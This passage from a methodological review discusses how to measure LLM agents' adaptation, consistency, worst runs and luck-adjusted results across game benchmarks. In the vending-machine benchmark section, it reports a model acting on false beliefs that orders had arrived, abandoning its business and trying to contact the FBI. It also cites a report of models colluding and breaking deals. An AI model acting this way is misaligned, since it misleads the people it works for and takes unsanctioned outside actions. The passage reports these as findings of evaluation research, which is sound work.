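$$0.668 \times 3 + 0.332 \times 5 = 3.66.$$

The table gives 4.01, which is impossible if both figures cover the same rounds.

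The paper's recovery curves are also a problematic measure of adaptation, because they track how quickly cooperation returns to its earlier level. If the opponent has switched from always cooperating to always defecting, returning to cooperation is a mistake, and an agent that defects for the rest of the game has adapted perfectly.

Such a test also needs a control in which nothing changes. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) includes one in an experiment on choosing software tools. Agents handled scheduling tasks with three interchangeable groups of tools, only one of which worked reliably at any time. At certain points, the reliable group changed without warning. Ye branched each run from a shared history, so that the reliable group changed in one branch and stayed the same in the control.

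The table shows the share of tool calls that went to the reliable group when reliability returned to a group that had worked earlier, and in the control:

| Model | After the change | Control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 86% |

The control shows a difference between two models that look the same after the change. GPT-5.5 was spreading its calls over several groups even without the change, while DeepSeek had often committed to one group and failed to follow the change. In the changed branch, GPT-5.5 completed every task because it always included the reliable group among its calls, while DeepSeek completed 75% of the tasks.

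Instructions can change this behaviour. Ye told the agents to reuse the tool that had last worked and to switch groups after a failure. On a combined accuracy score covering every change in a run, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek from 0.38 to 0.74, but two weaker models barely improved. So a low score under the ordinary prompt doesn't always mean a model can't adapt.

### Telling adaptation from dithering

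An agent is adapting when it changes course for a reason and in time for the change to help, and dithering when it changes course without a reason. Researchers need to know what triggered each change, when it happened and what the agent gained from it to tell the two apart.

For triggers, they can compare how often the agent switches after a relevant event and at other times. Suppose two agents each play 100 steps, and on ten of them something happens that calls for a new plan:

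| Agent | Switches on the 10 trigger steps | Switches on the other 90 | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 (90%) | 9 (10%) | 18% |
| B | 2 (20%) | 16 (18%) | 18% |

A responds to events, while B switches almost as often without them. The overall rate is the same for both.

Psychologists have a similar measure for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which players must discover a hidden sorting rule that changes without notice. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) counts how often a player abandons a strategy after five or more correct answers in a row. The feedback gives no reason to change at that point, so these switches may well be dithering.

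Different events can prompt people and models to change course. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports an experiment in which people chose repeatedly between two options. In one task, option B usually lost 1 point but occasionally paid 10. People switched away from B 67% of the time after the rare gain and 48% of the time after the usual loss. Surprise seemed to prompt them to switch even when the outcome was good. The language models did not show this effect and mostly chose the option with the best recent result.

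A trigger can also have opposite effects in different situations. In Lorè and colleagues' replays, Gemma received either a selfish or a cooperative message. The selfish message raised its expected switching by 11.9 points relative to the cooperative one if the partner had just played A, but lowered it by 24.3 points if the partner had just played B. Averaging over both situations would hide most of that response.

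Researchers can measure the delay between the event and the switch, but they have to decide how long to wait for the switch. When Andrews and colleagues shortened the limit for carrying out stated plans in Civilization VI from ten turns to five, the agents' overall score fell from 57.7% to 40.8%. Some plans that looked abandoned after five turns were just late, and the agents' instructions had asked for plans covering the next 5 to 10 turns.

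The value of a switch is the hardest part to measure. Researchers can replay the game many times from the moment of the switch, giving the agent the new goal in half of the replays and the old goal in the rest. If the agent wins 30% of the games with the new goal and 20% with the old one, the switch raised its win rate by 10 percentage points. The same switch 50 turns later might not raise it at all, because too little time remains to benefit from the new goal. Chen and colleagues suggest replays of this kind for Civilization V but haven't run them.

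*Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes four agents that competed in auctions or in a market where each firm chose how much to produce. Each agent kept a written set of strategies. Before an agent adopted a revision, the software tested the old and new versions in 64 pairs of simulations, against the same past opponents and with the same random seeds. The agent adopted the revision only if the new version's average payoff was at least 0.005 higher.

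In the auctions, the four agents together adopted 0.78 revisions per round of updates, compared with 3.98 for agents that revised without a test. Their bids also ended closer to the equilibrium, at a distance of 0.057 rather than 0.133. In the production game, the distances were 0.065 and 0.077. Using the same opponents and seeds for both versions halved the variance of the estimated gain in the auctions.

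Zhang and colleagues point out that making few changes isn't evidence of learning, since an acceptance test that rejected every change would keep the agents' strategies fixed. In the auctions, the tested agents mostly stayed near a reasonable starting strategy. In the production game, they improved, with the distance falling from 0.109 to 0.065. The researchers didn't run their method without the acceptance test, so the test's exact contribution is unknown.

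### How grouping and sampling change the rate

Before comparing two switching rates, researchers should also check that both use the same action categories. Suppose an agent alternates between training a worker and building a farm. Its switching rate is 1 if these count as separate actions, but 0 if both count as "economy". Merging categories can remove switches but never add any, so an agent with a detailed list of actions will tend to have a higher rate than one with a short list.

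Recording an agent's choices less often can raise or lower the measured rate of change. An agent that changes its goal every ten turns has a rate of about 0.1 if researchers record the goal every turn, but 1 if they record it every ten turns. An agent that alternates between two moves, ABABABABAB, has a rate of 1 if they record every move, but recording only every second move gives AAAAA and a rate of 0.

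## Spread between games and worst outcomes

Regret, phases and the switching rate all describe what happens inside a game. Researchers usually report them, like final scores, as averages over many games, and an average doesn't show whether the games were alike. Here are ten final scores for each of two invented agents, sorted from worst to best:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
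| Agent A | 46 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Agent B | 0 | 10 | 55 | 58 | 60 | 60 | 62 | 63 | 65 | 67 |

Both agents average 50. A scores close to 50 every time, while B beats A's best score in eight games and collapses in the other two. Several other measures separate them:

| Measure | Meaning | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Typical distance from the mean | 2.0 | 24.1 |
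| Median | Middle score | 50 | 60 |
| Minimum | Lowest score | 46 | 0 |
| Tail average | Mean of the worst fifth of games | 47 | 5 |
| Best of three | Average top score over all groups of three games | 51.7 | 64.0 |
| Success in all three | Share of groups of three in which every score is at least 40 | 100% | 47% |

### Measuring spread and bad results

For scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar{x}$, the standard deviation is

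$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}.$$

The standard deviation treats unusually good games the same as unusually bad ones. Suppose agent C's scores are 100 minus each of B's, so that C usually scores about 40 but twice reaches 90 or more. C has the same mean and standard deviation as B, but the worst fifth of its games averages 34, compared with 5 for B.

A *quantile* is the score below which a given share of games falls, and the median is the 50% quantile. Low quantiles are imprecise when there are few games. For example, B's 20% quantile lies between its second-lowest score, 10, and its third-lowest, 55. One common rule gives 10 and another gives 46. Neither value would change if B's worst score were −1,000 instead of 0.

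The tail average does take the size of the worst results into account. If the scores are in ascending order and the worst share $\alpha$ contains $m = \alpha n$ games, it is

$$T_\alpha = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_{(i)}.$$

The measure comes from finance, where it is called conditional value at risk. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) uses it to assess how reliably learning programs perform, along with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles. The paper applies both measures to changes during training, differences between training runs, and differences between repeated games by one finished agent. The last is the closest to testing a language model whose weights stay fixed.

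An agent can look much better by *best of k* than by *success in all k attempts*. If it succeeds with probability $p$ in each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$ and its chance of succeeding every time is $p^k$. For $p = 0.8$ and $k = 3$, these are 99% and 51%. (B's figure in the table is 47% rather than 51% because the groups never use the same game twice.) The results also depend on the threshold for success. If it were 55 points instead of 40, A would never succeed and B's 47% would not change.

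When a test contains many tasks, researchers have to calculate these figures for each task before averaging. In XiangqiBench, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 22.1% of its games. If all 119 positions had been equally hard for it, it should have won about 63 at least once in three attempts and only one all three times. It won 46 at least once and seven all three times. It evidently won fairly reliably from a few positions and almost never from many others.

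### How many games does a worst case need?

An agent's minimum score tends to fall as it plays more games. If an agent collapses in 5% of its games, the chance of at least one collapse in $n$ games is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 40% for 10 games and 92% for 50. An agent with 50 games will therefore usually have a lower minimum than an equally reliable agent with 10, so comparing their minimums would be unfair.

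The tail average estimates a quantity that doesn't depend on the number of games, but with few games the estimate is too high on average. If an agent's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, its worst fifth averages 10 in the long run. With five games, the worst fifth is a single game, and its expected score is 16.7. With 50 games, the expected tail average is 10.8.

An agent with no failures at all may still fail sometimes. To find how high its failure rate $p$ could plausibly be, researchers look for the rate at which $n$ games without a failure would have only a 5% chance of happening:

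$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an agent loses none of its n games, 3/n is an approximate upper bound on its loss rate, with 95% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100 of its tic-tac-toe games against a perfect opponent, so it could still lose up to about 3% of such games. For Codex's 18 wins in Brood War, the bound is about 17%, or 15% if calculated exactly. The bound assumes that the games are independent and that later games will resemble those in the test.

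### Good runs and collapses in a vending business

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, reported each model's worst run beside its average. Their agents operate a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and collecting the takings. Each run starts with $500, costs $2 a day and lasts for up to 2,000 messages. The score is the final value of the cash and unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person played once:

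| Player | Mean | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Sonnet had by far the highest mean, $2,218, but made money in only three of its five runs, compared with four of five for o3-mini. Its other two runs ended between $476 and $500, so the three profitable ones must have averaged about $3,375. An owner who could run the business only once would want to know about this split, which the mean doesn't show.

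In Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived and failed to stock the machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist and declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such failures and when the model's context window filled up, so running out of memory probably isn't the cause.

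The minimums are less informative. An agent that buys and sells nothing loses only the daily fee, so it would have $476 after 12 days. A failed run that ends early can therefore look better than one that goes on for months. Gemini 1.5 Flash's worst run ties with Sonnet's, although its average is about a quarter of Sonnet's.

Backlund and Petersson also point out that the human's worst result comes from one run and each model's from five. If the person's results followed the same distribution as Sonnet's, a single human run would still beat the worst of Sonnet's five runs five times in six. So the human's lead on this measure is weak evidence of steadier play, though Backlund and Petersson expect a person's results to vary less.

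Bad runs are less prominent in the successor, Vending-Bench 2. Its headline score is the cash balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. It also adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, which could make results vary more. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported a test in which three models ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, which could come from steady profits or from one excellent year among several poor ones.

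### When the harness causes the worst game

When an agent plays only five games, one faulty game can determine the minimum and shift the mean. *Same Agent, Different Score*, a blog post about testing small models on the text adventure Zork, gives an example. With the first version of the harness, Gemma 4 26B averaged 13.0 points over five games. One game ended at −10 because the harness had inserted false actions after the model's server timed out. Without that game, the average would have been 18.75.

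The second version stopped agents that seemed to be stuck in one place, and Gemma's average fell to 5.0. Two of its five games ended too early, while the model was still picking up useful objects in the kitchen. The third version let an agent stay in one place as long as it kept trying different actions, and Gemma's average rose to 19.0. Because the models played new games each time, luck may explain part of the change. Mistral Small 24B scored higher than Gemma in the first two versions and lower in the third.

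Gemma's five scores in the last version were 25, 25, 0, 40 and 5. Mistral averaged 12 and never scored below 5. The post recommends Mistral to anyone who gets only one attempt, and Gemma to anyone who can keep the best of several. That advice makes sense if scoring 0 is much worse than scoring 5. For someone who wants the most points from one attempt, Gemma is the better choice if its higher average is real, but the post says five games each are too few to establish this.

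Dropping failed games is no safer than keeping faulty ones. If long games with confused play are more likely to crash, excluding crashed games will remove many of an agent's worst results. Researchers need to decide in advance which faults invalidate a game, then report how many games they removed for each agent.

### Eliminations and rejected moves in Freeciv

Some games define a collapse in their rules, as Freeciv does with elimination. Liu and colleagues reported how often rivals eliminated each of their agents, which all used the same small model. Each agent played eight games from each of 45 starting positions. Because an eliminated agent scores zero, dividing an agent's mean score by its survival rate gives the last column, its mean score in the games it survived:

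| Agent | Mean score | Eliminated | Rejected moves | Mean if it survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.38 | 30.0% | 6.0% | 10.5 |
| Reflexion (prompting method) | 10.22 | 15.1% | 36.7% | 12.0 |
| SAGA (prompting method) | 13.23 | 8.8% | 41.6% | 14.5 |
| Trained on the judge | 21.30 | 9.7% | 0.1% | 23.6 |
| Trained on the final score | 23.21 | 4.2% | 0.3% | 24.2 |
| Trained on the in-game score | 23.29 | 3.5% | 0.3% | 24.1 |

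The agent trained on the judge's estimates scored 1.9 points less on average than the one trained on the final score. In games that both kinds of agent survived, the gap was about 0.6 points, so eliminations account for roughly two thirds of the difference. A developer who saw only the mean might try to improve the agent's economy, when defending its cities better would help more.

SAGA and the judge-trained agent had similar elimination rates, but their mean scores were eight points apart. An agent can avoid elimination fairly well and still play poorly, so the elimination rate should be reported with the mean score.

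Averaging each agent's worst tenth of games would add little here, because the result is zero for any agent that rivals eliminate in more than a tenth of its games. The untrained model and Reflexion would get the same average, although the untrained model was eliminated twice as often. The failure rate is the better measure when many failures end in the same minimum score.

The share of moves that the game's interface rejects predicts bad outcomes poorly. The interface rejected two in five of SAGA's moves, yet SAGA was the best of the six untrained agents that Liu and colleagues tested. Across those six, agents with more rejected moves tended to score higher. A rejected move wastes a decision without necessarily harming the position, and a method that tries more ambitious actions may also propose more illegal ones. Training reduced the rejection rate to 0.5% or less, whichever reward the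 researchers used, so the rate no longer helps distinguish the trained agents.

### Counting only the best game

In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report average and best scores rather than worst ones. Agents in their benchmark experiment in an unfamiliar environment, such as a grid with five kinds of symbol, and then describe its hidden rules. The best-score measure, *score@32*, takes maximum scores over 32 independent runs. They argue that this reduces the effect of unstable output and makes the assessment more robust.

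Score@32 reduces that effect by ignoring the unsuccessful runs. If an agent identifies a rule in only 5% of its runs, the chance that it does so at least once in 32 runs is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%. The agent would usually get credit for knowing the rule, although a user who ran it once would have a 95% chance of getting a wrong answer.

The definition is also ambiguous, because adding up the maximum scores "across all rule sets" could mean taking the best score for each rule separately. In the grid environment, each of the five rules is worth 20 points. If five runs each identified a different rule, the best run would score 20, but the sum of the best scores for each rule would be 100. A language model also grades the descriptions, so the maximum will tend to include the grading errors that raise scores the most.

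Best of $k$ is a sensible measure when someone can recognise the best attempt and discard the rest. For example, a player can keep one winning replay, and a programmer can use tests to find a solution that works. The measure is less suitable for an agent that has produced 32 theories about a hidden rule, because the agent still has to find out which one is right.

Best scores can also look like learning. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, tested agents on 20 new text games with hidden rules. In each trial, an agent plays a game five or ten times in a row. The measure *Max* takes the best score in each trial and averages it over three trials, on a scale where 100 is the reference score for the game. *Mean* averages all the games:

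| Kimi K3 agent | Max | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps nothing between games | 54.7 | 31.9 |
| Keeps full records of earlier games | 63.3 | 48.0 |

The agent without memory could not learn from earlier games, so the 23-point gap between its best and average scores came from variation alone. Memory raised the average by 16 points but the best score by only 9, because even without memory, an agent that plays several times gets some good results by luck.

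Li, Qiu and colleagues recruited 21 to 30 students for each game and report that the best of them had a Max of 84.3, higher than any agent. Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness had 81.8, and Claude Opus 5.5 in another harness had 80.1. But the human figure uses the player with the highest peak in each game, while the agents' figures average three trials. All the participants together had a Max of 43.6, lower than most of the agents. So some people can beat the best agents at some of these games, but a typical participant did much worse.

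Li, Qiu and colleagues also report standard deviations between trials. For Max over all 20 games, the standard deviation was 5.5 points for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 76.2, and 2.7 points for Opus 5.5. Dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ for the three trials gives standard errors of 3.2 and 1.6, so Opus 5.5's 3.9-point lead could easily be due to chance. The overall deviations also hide larger swings in single games, because good luck in one game offsets bad luck in another. In a game about chemical reactions, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had a Max of 89.1 and a standard deviation of 18.9. Two perfect trials and one with a best score of 67 would produce those figures.

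### Recovering after a worse game

Li, Qiu and colleagues measured how often a player who scored lower than in the previous game set a new personal best in the next one. The three best human players of each game did this after 13 of 39 drops (33%), and agents using Opus 5 did it after 52 of 238 (22%). The researchers interpret this as evidence that people recover from temporary failures more often than the agents do.

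That evidence is weak. Even if all these cases were independent, chance would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. They aren't, as the researchers acknowledge, because the same players contribute several cases each. The researchers also selected players for their high peak scores, which favours those who set a new best after a drop.

A player can also recover under this definition without learning anything. Suppose each score is an independent random draw, with no ties. After a drop in the second game, the third game has a one in three chance of being the best so far. After a drop in the third game, the next has a one in four chance, and so on. The comparison used seven games with five attempts each and three games with ten. Averaging over all the points at which a drop could occur gives

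$$\frac{7\left(\frac13+\frac14+\frac15\right) + 3\left(\frac13+\frac14+\cdots+\frac1{10}\right)}{7 \times 3 + 3 \times 8} \approx 0.22.$$

Random scores would therefore produce the same recovery rate as the agents, so the 22% rate is no evidence that they learned from setbacks. It doesn't prove that they failed to learn, either, since real scores have ties and trends.

The definition is also too strict for a player who is already doing well. Scores of 100, 90 and 100 count as a failure to recover, because the last game only equals the earlier best. Measuring how much of the lost score the player regains would avoid this. Researchers could also compare the result with that of an agent that has no memory between games, which would show how much of the rebound is chance.

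### Three meanings of stability

Papers use "stability" for at least three different properties:

| Property | What stays the same | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Steadiness within a game | The agent's action or goal from step to step | Switching rate |
| Similarity between repeated games | Results or actions when the agent plays again | Standard deviation, tail average, similarity of actions |
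| Robustness | Results when the prompt, rules or setting change | Difference between the original and changed versions |

An agent can have one of these properties without the others. For example, an agent that alternates between two moves in the same way every game is unsteady within each game but perfectly repeatable. It may also fail when its options are listed in a different order.

Learn2Play Bench has a real example from the game Poisoner, in which players choose dishes for a king and have to work out his tastes, which stay the same while the menus change. In one trial, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three of its five games, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. Its choices were very similar from game to game, but it had learned to choose by menu position instead of by the king's tastes.

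To measure the similarity of two games, Li, Qiu and colleagues match blocks of actions that occur in the same order. If the matching blocks contain $M$ actions and the games have $|a|$ and $|b|$ actions, the similarity is

$$\frac{2M}{|a| + |b|}.$$

Two ten-move games with six matching moves have a similarity of 0.6. Similarity between consecutive games averaged 0.54 for the best human players and 0.66 for the agents. The agents repeated more of their moves from one game to the next, which is useful after a good game and harmful after a bad one. The measure can't distinguish these cases, and it can be low for two games that follow the same plan in a different order.

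To measure robustness, the same researchers compared how fast agents improved when a game repeated exactly and when its characters or layout changed but its rules did not. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per game when the game repeated exactly and by 2.23 when it changed. Opus 5 improved by 4.10 and 3.51. Sonnet learned faster than Opus in the repeated game, but apparently more of what it learned applied only to the version it had seen.

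### Does STAR measure stability?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, say that their benchmark STAR measures "outcome stability" as well as wins. In STAR, two language models command armies on a map of hexagons, either in turns or in real time. The paper compares models by win rate, by an ordinary Elo rating and by a *performance-weighted* rating. The weighted rating multiplies each Elo update by

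$$M = 1 + \alpha\,\frac{\text{surviving units}}{\text{total units}} + \beta\left(1 - \min\left(\frac{\text{game length}}{\text{maximum length}},\, 1\right)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each bonus. A winner gains more points if it wins quickly and keeps more of its units.

Neither bonus measures stability. Suppose one agent wins ten games with half its units left each time, and another wins five with nearly all its units and five with almost none. If the games are equally long and the opponents equally strong, the two agents earn about the same total bonus, although only the first is consistent. The paper defines no measure of how much results vary. It prints a margin after each rating, such as 1206.1 ± 7.3, but doesn't explain the calculation.

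The weighted rating may also be a poor measure of the quality of wins. Li, Chen and colleagues note that weighting raises the ratings of the strongest models and lowers those of the weakest, and they conclude that strong models win decisively and that weak models give up a lot even when they avoid defeat. But $M$ is never below 1, so it enlarges every update and pushes all ratings further from the average of 1000. In the turn-based table, the ten models whose ordinary ratings are at least 40 points from 1000 are all 1.4 to 1.6 times as far from it on the weighted scale. This stretching alone would produce most of the pattern, even if strong and weak models won in the same way.

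STAR does provide evidence about robustness, because some models played in both turn-based and real-time modes. Kimi-K2-Thinking won all its turn-based games and ranked first of 14, but it won only 21% of its real-time games and ranked 17th of 18. GLM-4.6 rose from fourth in turn-based play to first in real time. The set of opponents differed between modes, but Li, Chen and colleagues plausibly attribute most of the change to response time, since a model that thinks for longer acts less often. Response time also depends on the servers that run the model, so the same model could rank differently in real time on faster hardware.

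## When decision records say more than final scores

Decision records take more work to analyse than win counts, and every measure involves choices that other researchers can dispute. The extra work is most likely to be worthwhile when agents have played few games, nearly all games end the same way, or results depend heavily on luck.

### Few games

If an agent wins with probability $p$, its win rate over $n$ games has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a 50% win rate over 100 games, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. The difference between two such agents' win rates has a standard error of about 7 points.

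To plan a comparison, researchers choose the smallest difference they want to detect and the *power*, which is the chance of detecting it. With 80% power and the usual 5% significance threshold, each agent needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

games. Telling a 50% win rate from a 60% one takes 384 games per agent, and telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560.

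Few studies of long games come close to the number of runs they need. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 298 runs of Slay the Spire 2, with a median length of about 80 minutes. Its harness writes a new prompt for each decision instead of adding to a growing transcript. The main comparison switched parts of the prompt on and off, with ten runs per version. The barest version won three runs, and the versions with stored strategic advice won six each. Two equally good versions could easily differ by that much by chance ($p \approx 0.37$). If the true win rates were 30% and 60%, a study would need about 40 runs per version, according to the formula.

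Cheng and colleagues also checked prompt length, with only two runs per version. Two runs may be enough for this because the harness keeps prompt length within fixed limits, but they are far too few to compare win rates, and the paper doesn't use them for that. The main part of the prompt stayed near 5,000 tokens. In two rival agents that kept full transcripts, prompts started at about 9,000 tokens and reached 500,000 in the worst run.

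The number of games therefore depends on how much a measure varies from game to game. Suppose average regret per game is 0.030 for one agent and 0.036 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.012 between games. Detecting that difference takes

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.012^2}{0.006^2} \approx 63$$

games per agent. But those 63 games would show only that the agents differ in regret, which may or may not lead to a difference in wins.

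### Scores stuck at the bottom or the top

Playing more games doesn't help much in comparing agents if they all lose every game. Cheng and colleagues' two rival agents each lost all five of their runs, but one reached floor 17.6 on average and the other only floor 5.6. The second agent often sent invalid actions, which contributed to its early deaths. A developer would need to fix that agent's interface before working on its strategy.

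A more detailed score still requires enough games. Cheng and colleagues also calculated a score from the floors reached and bosses beaten, and used it to test the effect of stored advice and memories on two other models. Neither model won any of its five runs, with or without these additions. With them, Qwen 3.6's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. For both models, the 95% interval around the score with the additions includes the score without them, so neither change is clear.

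Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, studied whether people and agents improve with practice at three games. These were Four in a Row, Othello on a six-by-six board, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to trap a cat. The four agents could carry lessons from one game to the next. Win rates hardly moved:

| Player | Four in a Row, first and last ten games | Othello | CircleCat |
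|---|---|---|---|
| Median person | 0%, 10% | 0%, 0% | 20%, 20% |
| EvolveR | 10%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 10%, 0% |
| CEL, EvoTest and ReasoningBank | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The table may understate how much people improved because a person's first ten and last ten games can overlap. Participants played at least 11 games, and for someone who played exactly 11, nine games would count in both sets.

To look for improvement in the moves themselves, Guo and colleagues compared each move with a *greedy* move, the one that looks best at first sight. In Othello, that is the move that flips the most discs. A solver or search program gave every legal move a value $V$, which they converted into shares that add up to one:

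$$P(a) = \frac{e^{V(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{V(a')/\tau}}.$$

Here $\tau$ controls how strongly the shares favour the best moves. *Greedy value difference* is the average of $P(\text{move played}) - P(\text{greedy move})$. *Greedy trap avoidance* is the share of positions in which the player chose a better move than the greedy one, counting only positions where the greedy move is much worse than the best one.

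Suppose three moves have values of 2, 1 and 0, the greedy move is the worst, and $\tau = 1$. The shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A player who picks the middle move gets a value difference of about 0.15, compared with 0.58 for the best move, but both choices count fully as avoiding the trap. A random player would avoid it two times in three, so avoidance rates should be compared with that baseline.

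People improved on most of the action measures. All 12 Four in a Row players agreed with the solver more often in their last three games than in their first three. In Othello, 10 of 11 people chose the best move more often in positions where it mattered most. If each person were equally likely to improve or get worse, a result at least that strong would happen less than 1% of the time. Only 7 of 11 got better at keeping more legal moves than their opponent, which could easily be chance.

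The agents' gains were irregular and often disappeared in later games. In two consecutive Othello games, ReasoningBank lost 12–24 and 11–25. Both times it had no legal move at steps 31 and 33, although in the second game it had written that it needed to preserve its ability to move. This repeated failure is visible in the decision records but not in the final scores, which show only two heavy defeats.

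But when nobody wins, researchers can't check whether a better action score leads to more wins. The median Othello player still won none of the last ten games. A weaker opponent would help, because win rates could then rise above zero. BotzoneBench, for example, starts its ladder of programs with one that makes random moves.

A final score also can't distinguish between agents that reach its maximum. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scores the sliding-tile game 2048 by the agent's progress towards making a 2048 tile, up to a maximum of 100. An agent that barely makes the tile on a crowded board gets the same 100 as one that could go on to make 8192. The simplest remedy is to let both keep playing, so decision records are more useful when researchers can't extend the game or make it harder.

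### Removing luck without favouring a player

In poker, luck can hide even a large difference in skill. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which four professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico over seven days. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge margin by professional standards, yet the result was on the edge of statistical significance.

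AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) estimates how much luck affected each hand and subtracts it from the result. Suppose all the bets are in, the pot is 100 chips, and the agent has a 60% chance of winning it with the last card, so its position is worth 60 chips before the card is dealt. If the agent wins, it receives 100 chips, of which 40 are good luck, and if it loses, it receives nothing, which is 60 chips of bad luck. The adjusted result is 60 chips either way.

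In general, if a random event has possible outcomes $a$ with known probabilities $p(a)$, and the outcome that occurs is $o$, the correction is

$$\text{luck} = u(o) - \sum_a p(a)\,u(a),$$

where $u$ is an estimate of the position's value after each outcome. This luck averages zero whatever values $u$ contains, because the formula subtracts its own average. Suppose a crude estimate puts the position at 80 chips after a winning card and 10 after a losing one:

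| Values used | Result if the card wins (60%) | Result if it loses (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Correct values (100 and 0) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Crude values (80 and 10) | 72 | 42 | 60 |

The crude values leave some luck in the results but don't change the average. Statisticians call this method a *control variate*.

If researchers know one player's policy, AIVAT can treat that player's random choices the way it treats cards. It also averages over the hidden hands that player could have held, weighting each hand by how likely it was to produce the same actions. When a language model plays against a poker program, researchers need to know only the program's policy.

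Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Correcting only for the luck of the cards reduced the standard deviation by 18%, while the full method reduced it by 68%. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands ($0.32^2 \approx 0.10$).

Game Arena's mirrored deals also reduce luck, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have to play each deal twice. AIVAT needs no extra hands.

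### The GTO Wizard benchmark

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, used AIVAT to score language models against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that approximates an equilibrium policy. Each model played 5,000 hands. These are some of the results, in big blinds per 100 hands:

| Agent | Actual winnings | Luck-adjusted winnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
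| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| Program that always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 beat one of the strongest poker programs in the world in actual winnings, but their results after the adjustment were heavy losses. Grok 4's adjusted result was about as bad as that of a program that folds every hand.

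The benchmark's output shows where GPT-5.4's luck came from. Averaging over the hands GTO Wizard AI could have held reduces GPT-5.4's score from +29.1 to +5.5. Subtracting another 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for GTO Wizard AI's random choices gives about −17.8.

The paper's main table appears to mix two kinds of margin. The ±3 for GPT-5.3 is one standard error, but the ±8.6 for Opus 4.6 is about two, so GPT-5.3's result looks much more precise relative to Opus 4.6's than it is. The 4.3-point gap between the two models is smaller than its standard error of 5.3.

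The savings matter because playing 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 cost $1,915 and took 636 hours of running time. Playing ten times as many would have cost about $19,000.

Luck adjustment also makes it easier to measure changes to the harness. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used the same benchmark to test a harness that gives the model expert advice for each situation. GPT-5.5's losses fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Even if the printed margins are single standard errors, the improvement is more than twice its standard error. Without AIVAT, that error would have been about three times as large, and the same improvement could have been mistaken for luck.

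AIVAT doesn't remove the luck of the language model's own random choices unless researchers know the model's probabilities. The benchmark also can't show how badly a model would do against an opponent that adapts, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first shared cards only with its very best hands, a habit that an observant opponent could exploit.

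The same approach could work in other games if researchers know the odds of each random event. In Slay the Spire, for example, they could use estimated win probabilities to value each shuffle and reward. Inaccurate estimates would make the method less effective at reducing the number of runs needed, but wouldn't bias the result towards any agent. The adjusted result would still measure winning, which is AIVAT's main advantage over most measures taken from decision records.

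### The case for final scores

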